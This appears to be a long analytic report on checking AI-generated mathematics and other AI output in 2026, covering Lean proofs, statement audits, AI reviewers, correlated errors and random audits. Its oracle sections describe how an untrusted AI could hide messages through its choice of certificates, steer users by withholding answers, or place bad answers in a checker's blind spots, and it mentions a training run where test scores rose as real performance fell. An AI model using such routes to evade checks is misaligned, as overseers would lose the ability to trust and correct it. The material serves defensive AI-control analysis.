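On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians expected the maximum number of pairs to grow barely faster than n, but the model found arrangements with far more. The same day, five mathematicians, including Noga Alon and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, published a shorter version of the proof that they had checked themselves. People did all of the checking that mattered, and the result was part of the literature within weeks.

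On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results, this time with a Lean proof for each. Kallel and El Louadi measured the files:

| | |
|---|---|
| Proofs, which the kernel checks | 20.6 MB |
| Statements, which people have to read | 55.6 KB |
| Ratio of proofs to statements | 379 to 1 |
| Definitions written specially for the statements | 218 |

So people had to read only about 0.26% of the material, but the 218 definitions made that part much harder to read. A reader who knows Mathlib can trust its definition of a group without looking at it, but has to compare a newly written definition with the standard one, which may take a specialist. The project's own records listed the statements as "agent-reviewed", meaning that another AI had reviewed them.

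The fourth result, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, shows what can go wrong. According to the conjecture, certain infinite groups can be recovered from the algebras that mathematicians build out of them. Within a day, a critique appeared claiming that OpenAI's groups did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted it, and other readers found an apparent mistake in the critique, which itself looked machine-written. Some people asked language models which side was right. According to Kallel and El Louadi, after four weeks no qualified specialist had read the 223-line statement and publicly explained what it meant.

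They treat this as evidence that formal proofs can't settle such disputes. But by their own account, the formal statement includes the disputed condition and defines it in the standard way. If so, the kernel had already verified that the groups satisfy the condition, and the critique was wrong. The remaining doubt was about the other custom definitions in the statement. The dispute lasted because few people could tell which part the kernel's check had settled.

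By September, *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) had examined 18 assessments of the ten results and found no confirmed error that still stood in any main result. The assessments varied in depth, and one reviewer wanted major revisions to a chapter that was too compressed to check fully. Another mathematician, Zhou, had independently found a counterexample to Connes's conjecture with help from an OpenAI model, so the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's argument has a flaw. Nobody had reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family of counterexamples.

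One of the reviewers' objections was mistaken. When software extracted the text from a PDF, it dropped the bar over a symbol, which changed the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. The reviewer was right that the resulting formula contained an error, but it was not the formula in the paper.

### The 722 manuscripts of October

OpenAI's October release was much larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced something worth publishing on roughly one in eleven. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of the results came from one agent working from one prompt.

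About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI cautioned that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). By 12 November, OpenAI had retracted three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error.

Lean code accompanying a paper doesn't mean that a program has checked the paper's main claim, and OpenAI never said it did. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that has been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

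Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the Lean proof may not follow the written argument. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a paper showing this for a result that OpenAI announced in September about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The mismatch doesn't matter to someone who needs only the theorem, but an engineer who borrows a method from the written proof is using a method that no program has checked.

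Five weeks after the October results were released, Buzzard wrote that nobody had systematically run his four tests on them, though he had no reason to think that any would fail. The delay arose because reading hundreds of statements in dozens of specialised fields takes people who know those fields, and nobody had the job of doing it. A lack of computers wasn't the cause, since steps 2 to 4 are mostly a matter of running programs.

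### One sentence about the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with Claude, without an accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes 175,187 files of Lean code with no comments. Alpöge said he had not mastered large parts of the argument, and that a written version had passed 250,000 pages.

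People verified this proof in a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several kernels accepted it.

The checking went so quickly because people had almost nothing to read. Mathlib already contained the formal statement in one sentence: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the negative even numbers, then the real part of s is 1/2. Experts had vetted this statement and the underlying definition of the zeta function before anyone had a proof. Human referees could not realistically check a proof almost a thousand times longer than an ordinary research paper, but its length makes little difference when a program checks it. The work left for people depends on how many new definitions the statement needs.

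Torres also describes a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo, which appeared on the same day and claimed to prove a more general form of the same hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months. About eight hours after it went online, several people had reported problems they found with the help of AI models.

*ProofVMM* (2026) concludes from the Riemann case that auditing the statement and checking the proof should be separate tasks. It proposes replacing the single label "verified" with five levels, so that readers can see which parts have passed.

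### Is human attention swamped?

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem by reading it, doubting it, simplifying it, teaching it and using it. Nobody does any of this with a long mechanical proof, so they thought such proofs could never earn the same trust. DeMillo and Lipton renewed the objection in 2026. They compare the October release to industrial pollution, and argue that human attention is finite and won't keep up with machines that produce proofs without limit.

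*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) replies that they were right that acceptance is social but wrong about what the social process would end up examining. By 2026, mathematicians trusted the kernel's result and were arguing about whether the formal statement matched the intended one. People still have to read skeptically, but they can concentrate on the statement.

Suppose a specialist needs two working days, or 16 hours, to read a statement that has many new definitions. Auditing one such statement for each of the 372 groups of results would take about 6,000 hours. An organisation with 1,000 checking hours a month would need six months, if its staff had the right specialisms. That is a serious backlog, but a few dozen mathematicians could clear it in a month, which would not be enough time for them to read the proofs.

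Kallel and El Louadi take a view closer to DeMillo and Lipton's. In their account, the number of results people can audit is H ÷ a, where H is the hours qualified readers have and a is the hours each audit takes. They say that AI makes results easier to produce but does not reduce a.

The Riemann proof is a counterexample. Its statement needed almost no new reading because people had already audited the definitions it used. If a new definition takes 16 hours to vet and 40 later theorems rely on it, the vetting averages 24 minutes per theorem. So a should fall as the library of vetted definitions grows, although the first theorems in any new area will still need a lot of vetting.

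For now, many areas are new in this sense. Mathlib lacks some of the terms needed to state the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, and one formal version relies on more than 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of a theorem classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

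An organisation in a hurry might let an AI write the whole library. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed attempt would probably do lasting damage. A wrong definition in a shared library would affect every theorem that used it.

Another reply to DeMillo and Lipton is that AI may learn to explain its proofs. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes M. Levent Doğan, who asks why anyone should assume that AI will be very good at proving theorems but unable to explain them. The essay says it does not assume this, and argues only that mathematicians should wait for the explanation before accepting the theorem.

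Whether to wait for an explanation depends on what the theorem is for. A mathematician who wants to extend the argument needs to understand it. But if a bank only needs to know that a code can't be broken in fewer than 2^100 steps, a valid proof of a faithful statement is enough, and an explanation adds little. DeMillo and Lipton's objection is therefore much stronger as a worry about the future of mathematics than as a limit on safe use.

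### An oracle that gives one bit

If people fix the formal statement before the oracle sees it, the oracle can't choose a misleading one. The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle, a thought experiment from the AI safety literature, is the extreme case of this idea. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is the usual set of axioms for mathematics.

The thought experiment is a conversation between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who keeps finding ways it could still do harm. Alice limits each answer to a few bits to keep the AI from manipulating its readers, and fixes its reply time to keep it from sending signals through delays. Bob then points out that even a choice between two policies could steer the world towards a hostile AI.

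Alice's last design has almost nothing left for the oracle to choose:

1. People select a theorem in advance.
2. The oracle sends a proof to a checker.
3. The checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it isn't.
4. Thermite destroys the checker, along with the proof.

Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis. Bob, who works on the mathematics of AI safety, says people in his field rarely know exactly which theorem they want. He thinks Alice's box would put some areas of mathematics decades ahead, but his own perhaps a week or a month ahead, because most of the work there is thinking up the theorems.

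Alice could also let the oracle suggest theorems. But then it would again have a wide choice of things to tell people, and it might propose an AI design with a hidden trap. Bob therefore objects that the features that make the oracle safe also make it useless.

### Why the NP-oracle hides its certificate

A related proposal, *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?*, extends the idea from theorems to all NP questions, meaning those whose "yes" answers have certificates that a computer can check quickly. An NP-oracle sends its certificate to a checker, and users see only whether the certificate passed.

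A question can have many valid certificates, and the oracle would choose which one to send. That is the reason to hide the certificate, even though it is often the part that people want. If 1,024 chip designs meet a specification, the oracle can convey 10 bits of information by choosing among them, because 2^10 = 1,024. A thousand such answers can convey 10,000 bits, enough for a message of about 1,250 letters. The oracle could also choose the one design with a flaw that the specification failed to rule out.

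The proposal has a way to recover a certificate without giving the oracle a choice. The users ask for the first one in alphabetical order among the shortest, and find it one symbol at a time. Say the valid certificates are 0110 and 1011:

1. Does any certificate start with 0? Yes.
2. Does any start with 00? No, so the second symbol is 1.
3. Does any start with 010? No, so the third symbol is 1.
4. Does any start with 0110? Yes, and the search is over.

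For each "yes", the oracle shows the checker a certificate, which the checker discards. Each "no" needs an interactive proof, like the one showing that no guest list works. The oracle cannot influence the result, because only one certificate fits the description. However, a design a million symbols long would take about a million questions, and nobody knows how much computing the oracle would need for the proofs.

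This removes the oracle's choice of answer but not its choice of whether to answer. If it can prove 20 theorems, it can withhold any of them, which allows about a million different patterns of answers and refusals. An oracle that knew how its users would react could steer them towards particular follow-up questions. The proposal calls this a potentially fatal problem. Users could decide on all their questions in advance, which would stop the steering but would also stop them from learning as they went. (They can deal with the timing of answers more easily, by always waiting for the same period before they look.)

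The method also does not make an incomplete specification safe. If most of the chip designs that meet the specification catch fire after a year, the alphabetically first one probably will too.

### Does 2026 refute the charge of uselessness?

In mathematics, programs largely do the checking. Binder ranked open problems by how often mathematicians write about them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Mathematicians had stated all of these problems long before, so there would have been plenty of questions for an oracle like Alice's to answer.

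Mathematicians would often have learned something new from the single bit. AI resolved about a third of the problems it settled in Binder's top 300 by disproving a conjecture, and most mathematicians had expected the unit distance conjecture to be true. To cover both possibilities, Alice could ask the oracle for a proof of the conjecture and then for a proof of its negation.

Even an expected "yes" can be valuable. Almost nobody doubted the Riemann hypothesis, which computers had confirmed for the first 12 trillion cases (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). But thousands of published results assume it, and a one-bit "yes" from a trustworthy checker, confirming a proof of it, turns them all into theorems.

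The thermite would have destroyed a lot of mathematics, though. Pagel expects the Riemann proof to contain new connections between branches of mathematics, but says nobody knows where they are in its 17 million lines. Likewise, a one-bit oracle could have reported only that a faster way to multiply matrices exists, not what it is. Mathematicians in 2026 kept the proofs, so they accepted a risk that Alice's design avoids.

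Bob's point about his own field is stronger. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle* gives 20 possible uses, most of them related to AI safety, including a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest". Readers replied that hardly any of these were theorems yet, and that turning them into theorems would be the hard part. Proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help anyone define "harmless" formally. The list's author thought only two or three of the uses were practical with the systems likely to exist in time.

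The charge is therefore wrong about fields with a large stock of exactly stated questions, and mostly right about fields without one.

### Outside mathematics

Software is the most promising field after mathematics, because a program is already a formal object. People can specify what a program should do and ask the oracle for the program and a proof that it meets the specification. Lean FRO, which develops Lean, lists a July 2026 Microsoft Research report on using Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in SymCrypt, Microsoft's encryption library.

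Cryptography suits the method because its algorithms have exact mathematical definitions. For most programs, somebody has to write the specification first, and it is easy to leave something out. For example, if the specification for a program that sorts a list of names requires only that the output be in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same names as the input, each the same number of times.

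For the hospital's dosing software, the specification might say that the program never gives more than the maximum dose for the patient's weight. A proof would cover every possible input, including a single bad value that a million random tests would almost certainly miss. But it wouldn't help if a nurse typed the weight in pounds and the program read it as kilograms. A more careful specification could require the program to ask for the units, but someone has to think of adding that requirement, because the proof won't reveal that it's missing.

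*StatClaim* (2026) describes a system that goes beyond pure mathematics by issuing Lean certificates for statistical claims. It withholds the certificate if the proof fails or takes too long. A certificate doesn't guarantee that the definitions mean what statisticians intend or that the software translated the claim into Lean correctly, and it can't show that the researchers recorded their data honestly.

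In the running example, the time each specification takes determines whether proofs help. The staff can check 200 program changes a month by hand. If the oracle supplies proofs, and writing and reviewing a specification takes two hours, they can approve 500. If it takes eight hours, they can approve only 125 and would do better to check by hand.

A specification saves much more staff time when it fits many answers. Many changes to software are meant to make it faster or tidier without altering what it does, and "the new version gives the same output as the old one for every input" covers all of them. If staff spend 100 hours stating that requirement correctly in formal language, the oracle can send them thousands of changes and they won't have to read any of the proofs. However, any faults in the old version's output will remain in the new one.

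Kallel and El Louadi recommend assigning the review of specifications to named people and setting aside time for it, because otherwise it will be skipped without anyone noticing. For some questions, though, nobody knows how to write the specification. A formal statement that a diet is good for people would have to include most of human biology, which biologists don't understand well enough to write down.

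## Using cheap, fallible checks to choose what gets a full one

When nobody can write a formal specification for a question, a program can't settle whether the answer is good. A cheap test can still give a hint. The test can be wrong quite often and still be useful, because the organisation uses it only to decide where its full checks go:

1. Run the cheap test on all 10,000 answers.
2. Rank the answers by score.
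3. Fully check the top 200 and use the ones that pass.

Mathematicians have worked this way with the problems that Paul Erdős left behind. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a project in which an AI screened 700 conjectures that a database listed as open, and human experts evaluated what passed the screening. They classified 13 of the conjectures as addressed. Five solutions seemed to be new, and the other eight were already in the literature.

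This kind of screening can raise the value of the answers the organisation can safely use, but there will still be at most 200 of them.

### How much a weak test can help

Lei You (2026), in *Epistemic Throughput*, worked out the most that screening can add. The total gain from a month's checks is about

I × B × (p + c × √(J × K ÷ B)).

- K is the number of answers screened.
- B is the number of full checks.
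- p is the share of answers that are worth a full check.
- I is the information gained by fully checking one of those.
- J is the quality of the screening, measured as the number of bits that a score conveys about whether an answer is worth checking.
- c is a constant of at most 0.59.

The part in brackets is the hit rate, the share of full checks that go to answers worth checking. If the test is useless, J is 0 and the hit rate is p, the same as picking answers at random.

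Suppose 100 of the 10,000 answers are worth checking, so p is 1%, and J is 0.001 bits. Then √(0.001 × 10,000 ÷ 200) is about 0.22, and multiplying by 0.59 gives 0.13. The hit rate therefore rises from 1% to at most about 14%, which means at most about 28 of the 200 checks go to answers worth checking, up from 2.

A test with J = 0.001 is very weak, about as good as one that flags 23% of the worthwhile answers and 10% of the rest. Such a test would flag 1,013 answers, 23 of them worthwhile. Staff who picked 200 of the flagged answers at random would have a hit rate of 2.3%, which is better than 1% but far below 14%.

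The reason is that the formula gives an upper bound, which is loose when worthwhile answers are rare. Working directly from the definition of J lowers the bound to about 4.5%, or nine checks in 200. Only a test that used all its information to pick out exactly 200 answers would reach that figure.

Ranking helps most when a few answers score far above the rest, as when a handful of bug reports come with a working attack. If the scores follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, such extremes are very rare, and the hit rate in the example is only about 2%. Screening a million answers instead of 10,000 would raise it to about 2.4%. With a fat-tailed distribution, where extremes are more common, the same increase could triple the part of the hit rate that comes from screening. As a test, Lei You suggests doubling the number of answers screened. If the best few don't get noticeably better, more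 screening isn't worthwhile.

The model also assumes that nobody is trying to fool the test. An adversarial oracle could write bad answers that score well and fill all 200 places with them. The staff would then get no good answers, and if their full checks had a false-accept rate of 20%, they would approve about 40 bad ones. This is a serious loss, but every bad answer still has to pass a full check before it is approved.

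An organisation might instead fully check the answers whose scores look suspicious and use the rest without a full check. The oracle can then get bad answers used just by making them look ordinary.

### When bad answers arrive faster than good ones

Even without an adversary, accepting whatever passes a fallible test can go badly wrong. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model a loop in which an AI generates candidates, a verifier accepts some of them, and the AI then trains on everything accepted so far. They ask when bad candidates start to enter the collection faster than good new ones. This happens once the false-accept rate exceeds

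(acceptance rate of good answers × share that are good and new) ÷ share that are bad.

Suppose that of 10,000 answers, 100 are good and new, 5,000 are bad, and the rest repeat things people already know. A test that accepts 90% of good answers would accept 90 of the good new ones. With a false-accept rate of 1.8%, it would also accept 90 bad ones, so above that rate it would accept more bad answers than good new ones. At 20%, the human checkers' rate in the planted-error example, it would accept 1,000 bad ones.

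The threshold falls as the easy discoveries run out, reaching 0.18% when only 0.1% of answers are good and new. So the same test that worked well in the first year may let through mostly bad answers by the third.

Accepting as many bad answers as good ones is also a very low standard. To keep bad answers to 5% of what it newly accepts, the organisation has to multiply the threshold by 0.05 ÷ 0.95, which lowers it from 1.8% to about 0.1%.

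The formula assumes that the AI rarely produces the same new discovery twice in one batch. If it often does, there are fewer distinct discoveries to offset the bad answers, and the true threshold is lower still. Training the AI on accepted answers can make the problem worse, because a bad answer that is accepted may become more likely to appear again. An organisation that never retrains its AI could have a milder version of this problem if it bases later questions on earlier answers.

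Better screening can also fail to keep up with volume. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, applications to a regulator triple while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by 50%, since 3 × 0.5 = 1.5.

### Contradictions, partial repeats and simulations

One of the tests that take the least effort is to ask the oracle related questions and see whether the answers are consistent. If it answers yes both when asked whether 61 is smaller than 72 and when asked whether 61 is larger than 72, the checker can tell that one answer is wrong without knowing any arithmetic.

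*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used such pairs to find mistakes that two AI models share. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs. In six of those pairs they also accept the true claim, so they contradict themselves and the checker catches them. In the other four they reject the true claim, which looks the same to the checker as a correct answer.

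The experiments covered 15 models. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but contradictions alone could establish only a lower bound of 2% to 11%. The test reveals less when a model is more consistent, and an adversarial oracle would avoid contradicting itself.

Another quick test is to repeat part of the work. If a report contains ten separate calculations and one is wrong, staff who redo two of them will find the error one time in five. They are much more likely to catch mistakes made early on. If the oracle mislabelled the data before it began, all ten calculations will be off and redoing any one of them will show it. It therefore makes sense to repeat the steps that everything else depends on.

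Simulation can test a design before anyone builds it, but a single run proves little. If a design fails in 1 run out of 100, one run will miss the problem 99% of the time, while 300 runs will miss it only about 5% of the time. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an account of using AI agents for economic theory, reports this weakness in its own numerical checks. Each check used a single random seed (the number that fixes a simulation's random choices), so a false claim could have passed because it happened to hold for that seed. More runs won't reveal a fault in something the simulation leaves out.

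### AI reviewers

Having another AI read the answer for mistakes is the test that has improved most. Researchers have measured how well this works by planting errors, as they did with human reviewers.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by altering the text and others by deleting parts of it. General-purpose language models and two commercial tools then reviewed the papers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports a similar experiment with 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers.

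| Experiment | Reviewer | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | Best single system | 71% |
| | Worst single system | 30% |
| | All systems pooled | 93% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | Best system | 71% |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | Best system | 81% |
| Both fields | Two open-weight models built for reviewing | Under 3% |

Human reviewers find between a quarter and a third of planted errors in controlled trials, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The best AI reviewers probably now catch more than an ordinary journal referee does, though the comparison is indirect because they were tested on different papers and errors. The best system in Litvak's test cost 30 cents a paper, so screening 10,000 answers of that length would cost about $3,000. But an organisation that picked one of the two open-weight reviewers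 would have almost no screening.

In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. One paper lacked the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no reviewer flagged this. A missing relief valve in a chemical plant design is the same kind of error.

Neither set of figures includes false alarms, which can use up the time screening was meant to save. The best system in Litvak's test made 512 comments on the ten papers to find its 71 errors. Nobody assessed whether the other comments were right. If a person needs five minutes to judge each comment, judging them all takes more than four hours a paper, nearly as long as the five-hour full check in the running example.

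*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses false alarms by splitting the reviewer's job in two. One AI checks a mathematical proof section by section and lists every suspected error. Another decides separately whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. The system rejects the proof only if the second AI confirms at least one such error. This works better than asking for a verdict on the whole proof because, as with human checkers, it is easier to judge a specific objection than to find one.

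The measure they use suits an organisation that is short of checkers. They fix the share of good answers that the system may wrongly reject, then see how many bad ones it removes. With a 5% limit on research-level problems, the system rejected 58% of the bad proofs, whereas taking a vote among repeated AI verdicts rejected 36%. The average number of full checks needed to find one good answer is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − s) ÷ (p × (1 − m)),

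where p is the share of answers that are good, s is the share of bad answers rejected and m is the share of good answers lost. If p is 1%, s is 58% and m is 5%, this comes to about 45 checks, compared with 100 without screening. On competition problems, a specially trained version rejected 90% of bad proofs, which would bring the figure down to about 12. These results are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the cut-off score using the same proofs they tested on.

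With stronger models, the same method found real mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues tried it on. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were fixed. The method also found an error that human readers and 12 rounds of review by other AI models had missed in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory.

Some AI reviewers may already make very few false accepts. *QED* (2026) describes a system whose verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. If the 197 rejected proofs were all bad, the false-accept rate could plausibly be as high as about 1.5%, just under the 1.8% threshold in the NOVA example. But many of those proofs were attempts at the same 18 projects, so they provide less evidence than 197 separate cases would.

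The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence had an AI review its 2026 submissions in under 24 hours. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, in 5,834 survey responses, people preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. These preferences don't establish that the AI reviews were correct.

### People checking with AI help

One compromise is to let a person decide with the AI's help. Experiments have had mixed results, and the largest was discouraging.

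*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on questions such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people working without help got 62.5% right by majority opinion, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78%.

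The researchers then gave people AI help. In one version people saw three possible answers with reasons, and in another the AI broke the question into parts and filled in most of them. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people did worse on questions that Sonnet got wrong. On those questions, people working alone were right 36.7% of the time, compared with only 20.6% for those who saw the three suggestions. The second kind of help had much the same effect. With help, people agreed with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong, which makes them less useful as a check on it.

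Other experiments found clearer benefits. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers of court cases worked 24% to 34% faster with an AI assistant, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams of people and AIs answered 81.7% of questions correctly. The people alone answered just over a third correctly, and the best AI on each team answered about three quarters correctly.

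Help worked in the courts but not in Shi and colleagues' experiment, probably because the court assistant gave citations, so reviewers could look up the relevant passage and decide for themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) similarly found that suggestions helped when they drew attention to the right part of the material, and failed when confirming them took more effort than answering the question unaided. An organisation should therefore probably ask its AI reviewer to say where to look, and have the human checker reach a verdict before seeing the AI's.

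Noticing an AI's mistake helps only if someone acts on it. *EduPanel* (2026) reports that experts who reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Even when they disagreed with the AI, they often left their own ratings unchanged.

### How far do AI models share blind spots?

All eleven AI systems in Litvak's ranking missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, the chance of all eleven overlooking a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so together they would almost certainly have found all 100. An organisation could get almost any accuracy it wanted by adding more AI reviewers if they made their mistakes independently, but shared misses like these limit how much adding reviewers helps.

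Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the overlap in a simpler task, where AI judges pick the better of two responses. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. Their ten small open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.21, so they were worth 10 ÷ 2.85, or about 3.5.

The strongest models' errors were more correlated. Three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent judges. If two judges are each wrong with probability e, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is e² + ρ × e × (1 − e). With e = 8%, that chance is 0.6% if the errors are independent and 4.8% if ρ is 0.56.

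Using models from several companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models from the same developer, but also between more accurate models in general. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of strong models from different companies overlapped about as much as those of models from the same company. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 under one method of reading their judgements, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Under another method, that share rose slightly. Even using a different type of system may not be enough. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and models designed specifically for making decisions were wrong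 in the same places.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, mixing strong and weak models added independent evidence. Six strong judges provided as much evidence as 1.9 independent ones, and adding five weak judges raised this to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three strong judges alone was still slightly more accurate than the mixed panel's, at 93.3% against 91.5%, because the weak judges were wrong so much more often.

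An AI's errors seem to correlate less with people's errors than with another AI's. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the correlation was 0.41 between an AI and unaided people, and 0.60 between two AIs from different companies. This is a good reason to keep some human checkers even when an AI reviewer is more accurate than they are.

Shared errors do the most damage when an organisation treats agreement as proof that an answer is right. They do less when reviewers are looking for faults, because only one reviewer needs to spot each fault, which is why pooling raised the catch in Litvak's test from 71 to 93.

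### Selecting hard against a weak test

A weak test can also become less reliable the more heavily an organisation relies on it. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 answers have an unusual flaw that causes the test to give them the highest scores. An organisation that fully checks the top 200 answers wastes ten checks on them, while one that acts on the top ten without full checks acts only on flawed answers. If the oracle produced ten times as many answers, about 100 would have the flaw, and they would take up half of the 200 full checks.

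Adding candidates doesn't lower quality with every imperfect test. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) prove in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* that if scores and true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.5, picking the top-scoring answer improves quality half as much as it would with a perfect test. More candidates still help in this case, but more slowly. Quality falls only if the test wrongly gives high scores to particular kinds of bad answers, which can then be picked more often as candidates are added.

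Their experiment with short computer programs shows this fall. The researchers measured a program's true quality by running it and finding the share of test cases it got right. The weak test judged a program only by which instructions it contained, without running it. A program picked at random got 8% of the cases right. Choosing the best of 2,048 by running them raised this to 83%. Choosing by the weak test improved the result up to about 512 candidates, but the result then fell back to 10%, even though the winning program's score on the weak test kept rising. In a larger version of the experiment, the results of choosing by the weak test levelled off without falling.

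Another experiment used AI judges on ordinary programming tasks. A weak judge became less reliable as the number of candidates grew, while a stronger one declined much less. An AI that tried to raise the judge's scores by writing persuasive answers failed. But picking the top-scoring answers from an honest batch was enough to select ones the judge had greatly overrated. So an organisation can end up with answers that score well because of flaws in its test, even if the oracle isn't trying to deceive anyone.

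Training an AI to score well on the test applies the same pressure much more strongly. In one training run, the score climbed while the programs' real performance fell by 90%. When the researchers kept updating the test with the true results for a tenth of the programs, real performance ended up six times higher than without the updates. An organisation can similarly use the results of its 200 full checks each month to correct its screening test.

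### Should AI check AI?

Monperrus, a software researcher, argues that people should not check AI's work at all. He reasons that a reviewer can keep up only with an author who works at a similar speed, and that a reviewer who falls behind ends up approving everything. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", and he concludes that the only stable arrangement is for AI to both write and review.

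Catalini and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, writing that using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence". In their model, the cost of a check is the lower of what a human check and an AI check would cost. As computing gets cheaper, AI checks make more work look affordable to verify. But if the checker and the AI it checks fail in the same ways, the share of work that is sound can fall while the share that has passed a check stays high.

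Monperrus is right about speed, and the fall in attention at overloaded conferences and software projects supports him. But his argument doesn't address shared errors, and the experiments show that these are large, which supports Catalini and colleagues. An AI reviewer with shared errors is still useful, but less so, and whether it is good enough depends on the stakes.

Suppose each of the 10,000 answers brings a benefit of 1, but 1% are bad and do harm of 200 each. Using them all unchecked would produce a net loss of 10,000. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 30% of bad answers, about the same share as the best system in Litvak's test, and wrongly rejects 10% of good ones. It would pass 8,910 good answers and 30 bad ones, and using those would produce a net benefit of 8,940 − 6,000 = 2,940. Perfect full checks on 200 answers would secure a benefit of at most 200. For answers like these, the risk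 can be acceptable without a full check.

For the hospital's dosing software, where a bad answer does harm of 1,000,000, the same reviewer would be no substitute for a full check. The calculation for the lower-stakes answers holds only if the errors are accidental. If the oracle knew the reviewer's blind spots and placed all 100 bad answers in them, using everything that passed would lose 10,990 units, more than using no reviewer. The reviewer would approve about nine in ten answers whether the errors were accidental or deliberate, so the organisation couldn't tell from the verdicts which they were.

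## Checking a random share of the answers

An oracle that knows how a screening test works can put its bad answers where the test won't catch them. It can't do this if the answers to check are picked at random. In a random audit, the staff in the running example wait until the oracle has given all 10,000 of the month's answers, then pick 200 at random and fully check those. Every answer has a 2% chance of being picked, whatever it looks like.

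### What 200 random checks can catch

Each bad answer has a 0.98 probability of not being drawn for checking. If k of the month's answers are bad, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.98^k.

| Bad answers among the 10,000 | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 35 | 51% |
| 150 | 95% |

In *On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, Aslam, Popa and Rivest give a rule of thumb they call the Rule of Three. A sample gives a 95% chance of finding at least one bad item if it is large enough to contain three on average. A sample of 200 answers contains three bad ones on average when 1.5% of all the answers are bad, or 150 in 10,000.

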